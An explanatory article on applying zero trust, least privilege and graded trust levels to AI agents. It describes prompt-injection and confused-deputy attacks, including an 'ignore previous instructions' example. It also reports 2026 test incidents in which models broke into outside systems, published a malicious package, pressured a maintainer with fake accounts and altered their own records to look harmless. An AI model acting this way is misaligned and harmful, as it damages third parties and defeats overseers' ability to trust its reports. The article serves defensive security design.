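# Zero trust and graded levels of trust for AI models and agents

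## What do zero trust and least privilege require?

Zero trust is an approach to computer security that checks each request for access and never grants one merely because of where a user, device or program sits on a network or what it was allowed to do before. It builds on an older rule, least privilege, which says that a person or program should have only the access its task needs. The basic rules date from the 1970s. Engineers developed zero trust and least privilege for employees, laptops and ordinary software, but companies now also give access to AI models that read email, query databases and approve payments. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five countries advised organisations to bring such systems into line with zero trust principles, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It is not obvious that the advice fits, because an AI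 model, unlike a laptop, can change its plans after reading a stranger's email.

### Four rules from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protecting data on computers shared by many people. Zero trust relies mostly on four of them.

Least privilege, the best known of these rules, gives a program only the access its job requires. For example, a program that prints payslips can read salaries but cannot change them. This limits the damage the program can do if it goes wrong, but doesn't make it less likely to go wrong. Security engineers use "blast radius" to mean the most damage a program could do with the access it has.

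Complete mediation means the system checks every access against the permissions in force at that moment. A hotel lock reads the card at each entry, so a card the front desk cancels at noon won't open the door at one o'clock. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of designs that save time by reusing an earlier approval, because the permission may have changed since.

Under fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless a rule allows it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which nobody can use to get in from the street. One reason to deny access by default is that mistakes are easier to notice. A person wrongly left off a list of permitted people will contact the help desk, but nobody reports a name missing from a list of banned people.

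Separation of privilege requires two keys held by different parties. A safe-deposit box, for example, opens only when the customer and the bank both use their keys, so deceiving a bank clerk is not enough to open it.

All four rules depend on knowing who is behind a request. The person, program or agent in whose name a request arrives is called the principal. Permissions and blame both attach to the principal, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder define it as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". The principal is easy to identify when a clerk types at a terminal, but hard to identify once one program acts for several people.

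### Google takes the trust out of its offices

Companies long did most of their security checks at the edge of the network. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) compares this approach to a medieval castle with thick walls, a moat and one guarded gate. Anyone who gets through the gate can move freely inside. It suited a time when everybody worked inside company buildings, but is much less suited to phones, home working and cloud services.

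Google's answer was to treat its own offices like a coffee shop. A laptop at a Google desk now landed on an "unprivileged network" that led to the internet, a few basic services and little else. Say an engineer wants to open the company's code-review tool. The request goes to a proxy, a server that stands in front of the application. The laptop presents a certificate that identifies it as a machine Google bought and manages. The engineer signs in with two kinds of proof and receives a short-lived token. Then an access control engine runs four checks:

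- The user belongs to the engineering group.
- The user has a high enough trust level.
- The laptop is a managed device in good standing.
- The laptop has a high enough trust level, which it can lose by missing a recent system update.

If any check fails, the engine refuses the request. It repeats the checks on every request, and they are the same whether the request comes from the office or an airport.

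Taking access away from people who are used to having it is the awkward part of moving to zero trust. Google first had software on each device record which traffic the new rules would have blocked. It then identified users whose traffic complied more than 99.9% of the time over 30 days, and turned on blocking for those above 99.99%. Another 30 days without problems was a strong signal to move the device over. Users could turn the blocking off if it got in their way. In late 2014 the move was still going on, and some older programs did not fit the new rules.

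Ward and Beyer report that the groups that had moved by then lost no productivity. They give no figures on attacks stopped, so the paper is better evidence that a large company can work this way than that doing so makes it safer. Twelve years later, in *Going Beyond Zero*, two Google security executives, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026), called the adoption a success, but they also gave no figures.

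The four checks establish who is asking and from which machine, but not what the request is for. A program running on the engineer's laptop under the engineer's login could pass all four.

### The general version

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) turned the approach into a general design for NIST, the US standards institute. It compares the problem to an airport, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and then mix with staff and crew in the terminal, and everyone inside counts as trusted. Zero trust shrinks the trusted area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to what needs protecting, so that few people share a space on the basis of a single check.

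The document sets out seven tenets, in short:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. All communication gets the same protection, inside the company's network or outside it.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege that the task needs.
4. The decision follows a policy that takes in current facts, such as the user, the program, the state of the device and sometimes recent behaviour.
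5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its devices and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorization (deciding what they may do) come before access, and the system goes on re-evaluating both.
7. The organisation collects what it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the rules.

Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal, and they expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and older designs for an indefinite time. The third tenet is also looser than complete mediation in the 1975 sense, which requires a check on every access. A session can contain many accesses, and the NIST text allows trust to have been evaluated "sometime recently". That may be close enough for a person opening a database, but it leaves a lot unchecked when software can make hundreds of requests in a session.

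Three components carry out the tenets. The policy engine decides whether to allow a request. The policy administrator opens or closes the connection based on that decision. Every request must pass through the enforcement point, which carries out the decision.

Suppose an employee with a company laptop wants to open the human resources database. A small client program on the laptop forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine checks the user, the laptop, the database's requirements and any reports of current attacks, approves or denies the request using fixed criteria or a score, and logs the decision. If the engine approves the request, the administrator issues any key the session needs and configures the enforcement point, which here is a gateway directly in front of the database. The client and gateway then connect and exchange encrypted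 data. When the employee finishes, the session times out or a security alert comes in, the administrator has the connection closed.

These components communicate over a separate channel, the control plane, which ordinary programs and databases cannot reach directly. The channel is separate because a requester that could write to the policy engine could approve its own requests. The policy engine also concentrates risk, because an administrator who misconfigures it can grant access that should be denied, and an outage can stop the whole organisation from working.

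Despite its name, zero trust still allows access. An organisation could cut a database off from the network and leave one wired terminal in a locked room, but Rose and colleagues reject that as out of proportion in most cases, since people have work to do. Zero trust instead grants access to a stated resource for a limited purpose and time, and that access does not carry over to the next resource. Whoever holds it can still abuse it within those limits. For example, Rose and colleagues note that an attacker with a human resources employee's credentials and laptop may still get into the employee database.

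### Agents, harnesses and hidden instructions

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, data and memory so that it can carry out a task in several steps. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. It cannot send an email by itself, but it can produce a request to send one. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, then passes that request on, changes it or refuses it. The harness is therefore a natural place for an enforcement point, especially since it runs fixed code that persuasion cannot change.

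In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers have a proper fix for SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, since it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equally complete fix.

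### The confused deputy

The danger of a hidden instruction comes from the access of the program that follows it. This problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The staff had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the same directory also held the billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

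Hardy could find no faulty line in the code that wrote the output. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler got its licence. The compiler "serves two masters", the customer and the system, and its request to open a file didn't show which of them the request was for. A program is a confused deputy when it has more access than its caller and the caller leads it to use that access on the caller's behalf. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both names a file and carries permission to use it. The customer has to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, so a customer without a ticket for the billing records can't have the compiler write to them.

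The compiler's licence was a case of ambient authority, which is permission that a program carries and can use for anything it does, without anybody selecting it for the request at hand. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues against the common belief that lists of permitted users are equivalent to capabilities, and concludes that confused deputy problems are "inherent in ambient authority systems". An AI agent that logs in as its user and inherits all the user's permissions is a nearly pure case of ambient authority. While summarising a contract, for example, it also has access to the mailbox, the shared drives and the payment system.

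The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give a hypothetical example of how this could go wrong. An organisation sets up an agent to handle procurement approvals and vendor correspondence. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow, one that nobody had rated as risky, and uses it to send carefully worded requests. The procurement agent changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal, because every action appears under the name of a trusted agent.

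Here the agent got its access directly from the organisation instead of inheriting it from an employee, but the effect is the same, because any request that reaches the agent can use all of that access. BeyondCorp-style checks would not have helped much, since the agent was the program it appeared to be. The 1975 rules would have helped more. Least privilege would have kept an agent that only needs to read contracts from editing them, and a second key for payments would have required a person to approve them before any money moved.

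*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) puts the condition in symbols. Let $R$ be the set of all permitted pairs of a requester and a resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it opens a resource for which

$$(\text{user}, \text{resource}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (\text{agent}, \text{resource}) \in R.$$

An employee without access to the human resources database could see all salaries by asking an agent that has access. A policy engine could prevent this by checking the user's permissions as well as the agent's. That check does not catch an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email, because the user may well have permission for the action, and the stranger, who does not, is not a principal in the system.

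*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces such a case through two agents. A user asks the first to summarise the invoices in an inbox, a read-only task. One message contains text that calls for a payment. The first agent passes this request to a second agent, which handles finance, but does not pass on the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can confirm who made the call but cannot tell that a sentence in an email triggered it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction, so the second agent is unlikely to object.

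Hardy could repair the compiler by changing how it received its permissions, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that no comparable repair exists for the model itself. The alternative is to use fixed safeguards outside the model to limit what its output can trigger. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C advises that it may be the wrong place for a language model.

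## Why treat an AI model as a component that may fail or misbehave?

An agent might do something harmful because of a stranger's email, but also because of its own mistake or misalignment. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers, and the agent sends £40,000 to the wrong account. It may have confused two suppliers with similar names, which would be a mistake. An invoice may have contained hidden text with new bank details, which would be manipulation by an outsider. Or a manager may have told the agent to clear the backlog by Friday, and it skipped a required check that was slowing it down. That would be misalignment, which means that a model pursues something its developer or user did not intend, without an outside attacker.

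The payment system's log would look much the same each time, with the right agent's name, a valid credential and a payment the agent had permission to make.

### What identity checks and access limits can do

Stronger identity checks would not have prevented the honest error, because nobody impersonated anyone. Giving the agent less access would have reduced the loss. An agent that can pay at most £5,000 at a time, and only to suppliers already on file, can still pick the wrong supplier, but the company loses £5,000 instead of £40,000. The log is also fairly useful in this case, because the agent has no reason to misdescribe what it did.

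As in the procurement example, identity checks and logs miss manipulation because the agent is genuine and its activity looks normal. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) call this the "hijacked authorized agent" in *Attestation is All You Need*. They consider an agent that analyses data on a shared supercomputer under a scientist's login.

Giving an agent narrower access provides more protection. A scientist with three projects typically gives the agent access to all three datasets, even when the task concerns only one. Li and colleagues built a system that restricts each agent to the files, tools and network addresses its task needs. Those limits alone detected 75% of the attacks in their tests, and the system needed a list of known attack patterns to detect the rest.

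Logs and access limits are less effective against misalignment. The log may include the model's written reasoning, which may contain a plausible excuse. Identity checks again make no difference. Reducing access helps, but the limits need to have fewer gaps. Unlike an agent that runs into a limit by mistake, a misaligned agent may try one route after another until something works. In 2026 several models did this on the open internet.

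### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into the systems of outside organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of them, and *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) adds the fourth and a much longer analysis.

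All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario, a target machine and a piece of secret data to retrieve. The same outside partner built them all. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. No prompt listed which systems were in scope. Anthropic also ran the models without its products' safeguards against hacking, as is standard in tests of hacking ability.

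The earliest incident, from January 2026, involved a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to abort, but the command failed because the harness was also misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it got into a third party's machine, collected more credentials, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information. Anthropic is less worried about this case than about the others, largely because the model kept trying to stop, but has not yet studied it as closely.

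In an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After failing for a long time, it came across a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded the company's user records, altered some and deleted an account. The model attacked the same company in four runs. In its reasoning, it plainly described the company's site as real, but it treated the site as part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. Anthropic called this reckless, since the model almost never asked whether it had permission.

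The third case involved an internal research model. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while looking for it the model reached the public internet. It tested whether this internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It then got into one outside system, downloaded files and installed a script to control the system remotely. When it recognised a real company's name, it declared the system out of scope and stopped. Anthropic saw some concern for outsiders here, along with biased reasoning. The model may also have stopped by luck, since it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of Anthropic's replays from that point.

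Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that scan new packages in isolation. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

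Mythos 5 used valid credentials, so that database handled it like any other authorised user. Better identity checks might have helped the firm under attack. Google's BeyondCorp system, for example, also checks the device, so it would probably have refused a valid credential from an unknown machine. But such checks do little for the organisation running the agent, which already knows which agent it is.

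In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. By September, it judged the behaviour misaligned. It found recklessness in pursuit of the task and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. For example, when Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run separately, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

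Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said. One of its monitoring systems would probably have made a similar mistake and missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning made the activity look permitted. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four cases. These are a company's findings about its own products, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently.

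### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. This time, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

To measure what the models could do under the conditions a skilled human attacker would have, AISI let them download tools and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The instructions did not rule out using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people, because AISI had not thought such a rule necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that the task had no solution within its scope. AISI had set no technical limit on which sites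 the agents could reach and what they could do there.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they came from nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which is a good reason to keep logs where an agent cannot change them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

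*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI (2026) published in October, treats the episode as partly a failure of alignment. The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". The model described the maintainer as simulated, and it gave bad reasons that always favoured carrying on. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour to be severe overreach and dishonesty.

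Other companies had similar incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an August notice from Meta about an outside test of its Muse Spark 1.1 model, and a September statement by Google that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside systems. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Those models got past an existing boundary, so missing limits are only part of the problem.

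### Telling a mistake from misalignment

When investigators can't tell from a log whether a model made an honest error or is misaligned, they can sometimes find out by replaying the run. They change one fact and restart the model from a point in the recorded run. If the model was simply mistaken about that fact, correcting it should change what the model does.

Anthropic ran such replays with Opus 4.7. In unaltered replays, the model accessed the real company's system about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was an established business barely changed the rate (67%), which makes sense because the model had already described the company as real. A banner prohibiting access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining access was read-only. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The model seems to have misunderstood what it was permitted to do, although a careful model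 would have checked.

Mythos 5 reacted differently. Just before the model committed to publishing the package, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model's reasoning acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

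AISI's replays are more troubling. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 clarifications to the summary from which Mythos 5 resumed its work, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. About four clarifications were enough for the model to usually say, when asked separately, that attacking was out of scope and would harm someone. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

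A model's ability to state the rules correctly is poor evidence that it will follow them, and writing the rules into the prompt is a weak way to enforce them. Anthropic found that a reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own work came after it. An enforcement point outside the model applies the same rule on every turn. Some of the most direct evidence for limiting access comes from Anthropic, which believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

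### Do these cases justify distrusting every model?

There is reason to be cautious about these results, because the tests gave models hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and removed the usual safeguards. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in AISI's setup attacked real targets. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning in July that three isolated incidents were not a controlled experiment.

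Ordinary deployments also have more protection. Anthropic found that the filters on its public models would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely. It searched about 481 million transcripts from its internal testing and training and found no other cases as severe. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

Newer Claude models also did better than Mythos 5 in simulations. The two organisations used different scenarios and counted different things, so the columns below cannot be compared.

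| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise (Anthropic) | Tried to leave its test environment during non-hacking work (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |

These figures come from scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, so a company can't use them to estimate how often its own agent will misbehave. The scenarios in the last column involved software engineering, data work and running computer systems, which suggests that misbehaviour isn't limited to hacking tasks.

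It isn't clear how much of the improvement is real. The newer Claude models reasoned that they might be in an alignment test more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of AISI's scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognising these tests. When AISI replayed the July incident, Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven main models that never continued the attack.

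Newer models do not always behave better. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted these attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, at a rate of 32% compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning usually described the simulation's results as fabricated, so its behaviour on a real network might differ.

The incidents don't show that a typical model in a typical office is likely to attack anyone, but a designer should plan for the worst plausible behaviour, not the average. AISI draws this lesson for its own tests, writing that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

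One reason to treat a model as a component that may fail is that rare failures add up over many tasks. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 tasks. Almost everyone who uses it will find it reliable, but a company that gives it a million tasks a year should expect about ten serious failures a year. How much harm they do depends on what the agent had access to at the time.

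I think a stronger argument, and the decisive one for anyone choosing a model, is that nobody knew beforehand which model would be the bad one.

Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe in Mythos 5. The company had trained two versions and chosen the one its employees found much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the range Anthropic had seen before. Anthropic now considers leaving certain alignment exercises out of that version's training a mistake. A customer who set the model's access according to its test results would have had little warning of the misalignment.

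However, planning for the worst can make agents less useful. AISI had a reason for allowing internet access, and an agent with no access to anything is safe but useless. The incidents support the rule that an organisation should not grant access that is safe only if the model behaves well, which is narrower than treating every model as hostile. This rule may require very little for an agent that drafts replies for a clerk to send, but an agent that can publish software or move money needs limits that hold even if the model looks for a way around them.

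Somebody also has to decide what counts as plausible and keep that decision up to date. AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier generations of models open internet access, and it admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

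## What would graded levels of trust mean in operation?

Suppose a company's security policy describes its email agent as "trusted". The engineer who configures the policy engine can't turn that word into a rule without knowing whether the agent may send mail or only read it, whether the permission covers just the support inbox or the chief executive's as well, and when it ends. The engineer also needs to know what the trust is based on. If it is based on a test in March and the company changed models in April, the test result may no longer apply.

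A trust level is a set of rules that an organisation fixes in advance for one use of a model. The rules cover what the model may do, which data it may use, how much it may do without approval and how its work is reviewed, along with the evidence required before the level is granted. For example, once an agent has handled 200 old support messages without a serious error, a company might let it draft replies to the support inbox until the end of the month, with a clerk sending each one. The same model could have a very different level in the finance department.

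### Version, run, input and user

When people call an agent trusted, they may mean that they trust the model version, the current run, the material the agent is reading, or the person it is working for. Confidence in one of these is only weak evidence that the others can be trusted.

Evidence about a model version can go out of date in a day. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes an agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to incidents. It can read production logs, post in the company's chat and draft a report afterwards. In November 2025, the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. The agent then found the cause of an incident before the human responder had arrived and, for the first time, messaged a code-writing agent to ask for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it reached the live system, so it did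 no harm, and Anthropic now uses this kind of cooperation regularly. But no one could have predicted it from the old version's record. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, concludes that companies should not base their limits on what today's model seems unable to do.

Changes other than a new model also matter. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates the question of whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the current system. A genuine test report can describe an agent with a different prompt, tool or memory. Evidence can also stop applying when conditions change but the agent does not. For example, a trading agent's test results from calm markets are little guide to how it will behave in a crash.

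Even an unchanged version can behave differently from one run to the next. Mythos 5 misbehaved in only a minority of its runs in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, so someone who watched one of the other runs would have seen nothing wrong. A run also changes as the agent takes in more data and instructions. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet company Cloudflare, therefore starts from the rule "Do not trust the run" and does not carry permission for one action over to the next.

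When reviewing a new agent, Clinton first asks what it will read that an attacker could plausibly have written or altered, such as outside email, web pages or public code. If the answer is nothing, Clinton puts the agent-specific risk near zero. That seems too low, since none of Anthropic's four incidents began with a hostile document, and Clinton's own review also covers what a misaligned agent could damage. Silverlock is stricter about input that nobody has classified. A run that begins with such input starts with restricted access or does not start.

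Trust in the user is different again, because one agent may serve several people. Silverlock imagines an agent in a team's chat channel where Alice is allowed to see revenue figures but Bob is not. The agent summarises a discussion for Alice using a source that only she can open, and then Bob asks it a question. If the agent reuses the summary, it leaks the figures, even though the model has made no error and nobody has attacked it. If it uses only sources that both can open, it is less useful to Alice. Silverlock doubts that anyone can yet build a complete solution for shared agents.

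### How a policy engine computes trust

A policy engine makes its decision using what Rose and colleagues call a trust algorithm. They describe two choices in designing one.

An organisation can have the engine judge requests by fixed criteria or by a score. With fixed criteria, the organisation lists conditions for each resource, and the engine allows a request only if all of them hold. With a score, the engine gives each source of information a value, multiplies it by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold for that resource. If the total is low, the engine might still let the requester read a file but not change it.

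The other choice is whether to judge each request alone or together with earlier ones. Judging requests alone is faster, but an attacker who stays within a stolen account's permissions can go unnoticed. Rose and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. Each request is legitimate by itself, but an engine that tracks earlier requests can raise an alert when the daily count passes 100. They consider this kind of engine ideal, although not every organisation has the equipment for it, and they expect it to wrongly refuse some people while it is being tuned.

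Past behavior is harder to use with agents than with employees. An employee has a typical working day, while an agent might open 30 records for one task and 5,000 for the next, both for good reasons. The engine would need to compare the agent's requests with its current task as well as with its past behavior.

### A passing score that should fail

An invented case shows how a score can go wrong. An agent asks to pay a supplier, using bank details from an email whose sender nobody has verified. The policy engine scores three factors:

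- Identity gets 1.0, with a weight of 0.4, because the agent has proved which agent it is.
- Past conduct gets 0.9, with a weight of 0.3.
- Input source gets 0.1, with a weight of 0.3.

The total is

$$0.4 \times 1.0 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.40 + 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.70.$$

The threshold is 0.65, so the engine allows the payment. A fixed rule against paying into an account that appears only in an unverified message would have blocked it.

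With these weights, the payment would have gone through whatever the agent had read, because the total would still have been 0.67 if the input source had scored zero. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would block the payment, but it would also block a new agent with no record (0 for conduct) that works only from verified documents (1.0 for input), since that agent also scores exactly 0.70. The two cases call for different treatment, perhaps a refusal for one and a closer look for the other, but the engine cannot distinguish them by their totals.

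*Zero Trust Score-based Network-level Access Control in Enterprise Networks* (Bradatsch, Miroshkin and colleagues, 2023) calls this effect trust compensation, as when a secure laptop makes up for an untrustworthy user. It instead proposes scoring the user, the device and the connection separately and requiring each score to exceed the risk of the request. For example, if Alice enters the right password after five failed attempts, her user score is 0.3. She can still reach a server with a risk of 0.1, but not one with a risk of 0.5, however secure her laptop is. In the paper's prototype, separate scores took about as long to process as a single total (294 against 296 milliseconds under heavy load). The drawbacks are that experts have to set more weights and that the mathematics is more complicated, which leaves more room for error.

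Bradatsch and colleagues also collected 29 attributes that a company could score, from typing rhythm to how long ago the device was last reset. None of them is about who wrote the text that the requester has just read. That omission makes sense for employees with laptops, but a company that reused such a list for agents would leave out the factor that matters most in the payment case.

Later designs for agents use other ways to limit how far strong scores can offset weak ones. In *Agentic-ZTA* (2026), a refusal by any core check is final, and the engine calculates a weighted score only if there are no refusals. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) grades agents from 0 to 100 on ten measures. Security counts for 8% of the total, so an agent that scored 0 on security and 100 on everything else would get 92. To prevent this, *AgentAudit* caps the total at 30 if the agent scores below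 30 on security or on either of two other measures.

*SoK* (2025) applies the same idea to the risk of an action, and takes the highest of three values where an average would be possible:

$$R = \max(r_{\text{confidentiality}},\ r_{\text{irreversibility}},\ r_{\text{scope}}).$$

Deleting the only backup of a public website, for instance, might rate 0.1 for confidentiality, 0.9 for irreversibility and 0.2 for scope. The average of 0.4 makes the deletion look fairly safe, but the maximum is 0.9.

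Fixed rules can also be too broad. An agent that handles outside email couldn't do its job if a rule blocked every request after it read a stranger's message. The rule has to specify which actions it blocks, so that the agent can still read and draft messages but can't make payments. Once such rules have excluded the unacceptable cases, scores are still useful, for example for deciding which of the remaining requests need further review.

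### An illustration with four levels

The table below is an illustration, not a published standard. The levels run from advice to unattended action.

| Level | Tools | Data | Reversibility | Review | Expiry | What triggers demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read-only advice | Search and read | Files the task needs and the user may open | Nothing to undo, but no way to recall a leaked answer | The user judges each answer | End of the session | A request for files outside the task (access stops) |
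| 2. Drafting | Level 1 tools, plus saving drafts | Level 1 data, plus messages from outsiders | Full, by deleting the draft | A person approves each draft before it takes effect | End of the task | An attempt to send or publish directly |
| 3. Contained work | Editing files and running programs in an isolated workspace | Copies of the files the task needs, with no passwords or customer records | Full, by discarding the workspace | A person reviews the finished work before release | End of the task, or one day at most | An attempt to leave the workspace, or a new model version, prompt or tool |
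| 4. Unattended action | Named actions on live systems, with caps on number and value | Named internal records, with no text from outsiders | Usually possible, with a low cap on anything irreversible | A person checks a sample afterwards | End of the task, with the level itself lapsing after 30 days | Any level 3 trigger, a failed sample or one unexplained action |

An email agent that answers customers belongs at level 2 because it reads messages from strangers and sent emails can't be taken back. Clinton recommends the same default for a personal agent that handles email and uses web search results. It may create drafts, but a human must review anything before it goes outside the company. A year of excellent drafts would not qualify this agent for level 4, because the messages it reads would be no safer than at the start.

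A coding agent fits level 3. It can edit a copy of the project, run the tests, break things and start again without asking, but a person reads the result before it is merged into the main code. Anthropic's coding agents work roughly this way, on temporary machines without access to production keys. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, and it also lets them edit files without step-by-step approval well before it lets them merge and deploy code unattended. Its top level requires, among other things, a signed record of where each piece of work came from and automatic withdrawal if results get worse.

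The coding agent has a higher level of trust because a company can throw away bad code before anyone uses it. It is not necessarily more reliable than the other agent, and both could run on the same model.

The triggers in the table are mostly single events, such as an attempt to leave the workspace. A company might prefer to move agents up and down automatically using a running score, but that can fail in an unexpected way. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated a system with six levels and a score combining trust, stability and risk. An agent lost authority at once if its score fell by more than 0.10 in one step, and it needed three good readings in a row to rise a level.

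This worked when the score dropped suddenly. During a bad period of 20 steps, agents held more authority than their score justified for less than one step on average. When Shihab and colleagues spread the same decline over all 20 steps, no single drop was large enough to trigger a demotion. The system demoted no agents in 100 simulated runs, and agents held too much authority for about 16 of the 20 steps. Under a slower rule, which compared the score with the boundary of the current level, they held too much authority for about 10 steps.

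Two simulated agents in the same condition could also be three levels apart because their histories differed. The data were synthetic, so the figures do not predict how often this would happen in a company. But the flaw follows from the rule, so it would appear wherever the rule was used. A lower limit on the score would be an obvious fix, though Shihab and colleagues have not tested one. Expiry dates also help, because they end a permission even if nobody has noticed the decline.

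### Trust as what a run may still do

Silverlock uses "trust" in a different sense from the table. In the Cloudflare design, it means what a run can still do, and is "not a judgment about the model's intent or reliability". Every task starts with a fixed set of permissions. Certain events, such as reading protected financial data, remove some of these permissions, the same ones for every model, until somebody authorises a new task.

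The advantage of this design is that nobody has to estimate a model's character from tests, an approach that failed with Mythos 5, and an operator can check beforehand which permissions each event will remove. Its weakness is that somebody still has to decide which permissions a task starts with, such as the power to pay suppliers, and the model's record and the possible damage matter to that decision. The two meanings therefore work together quite well, since a trust level can set the most that a task may start with while Silverlock's measure tracks how much of that is left.

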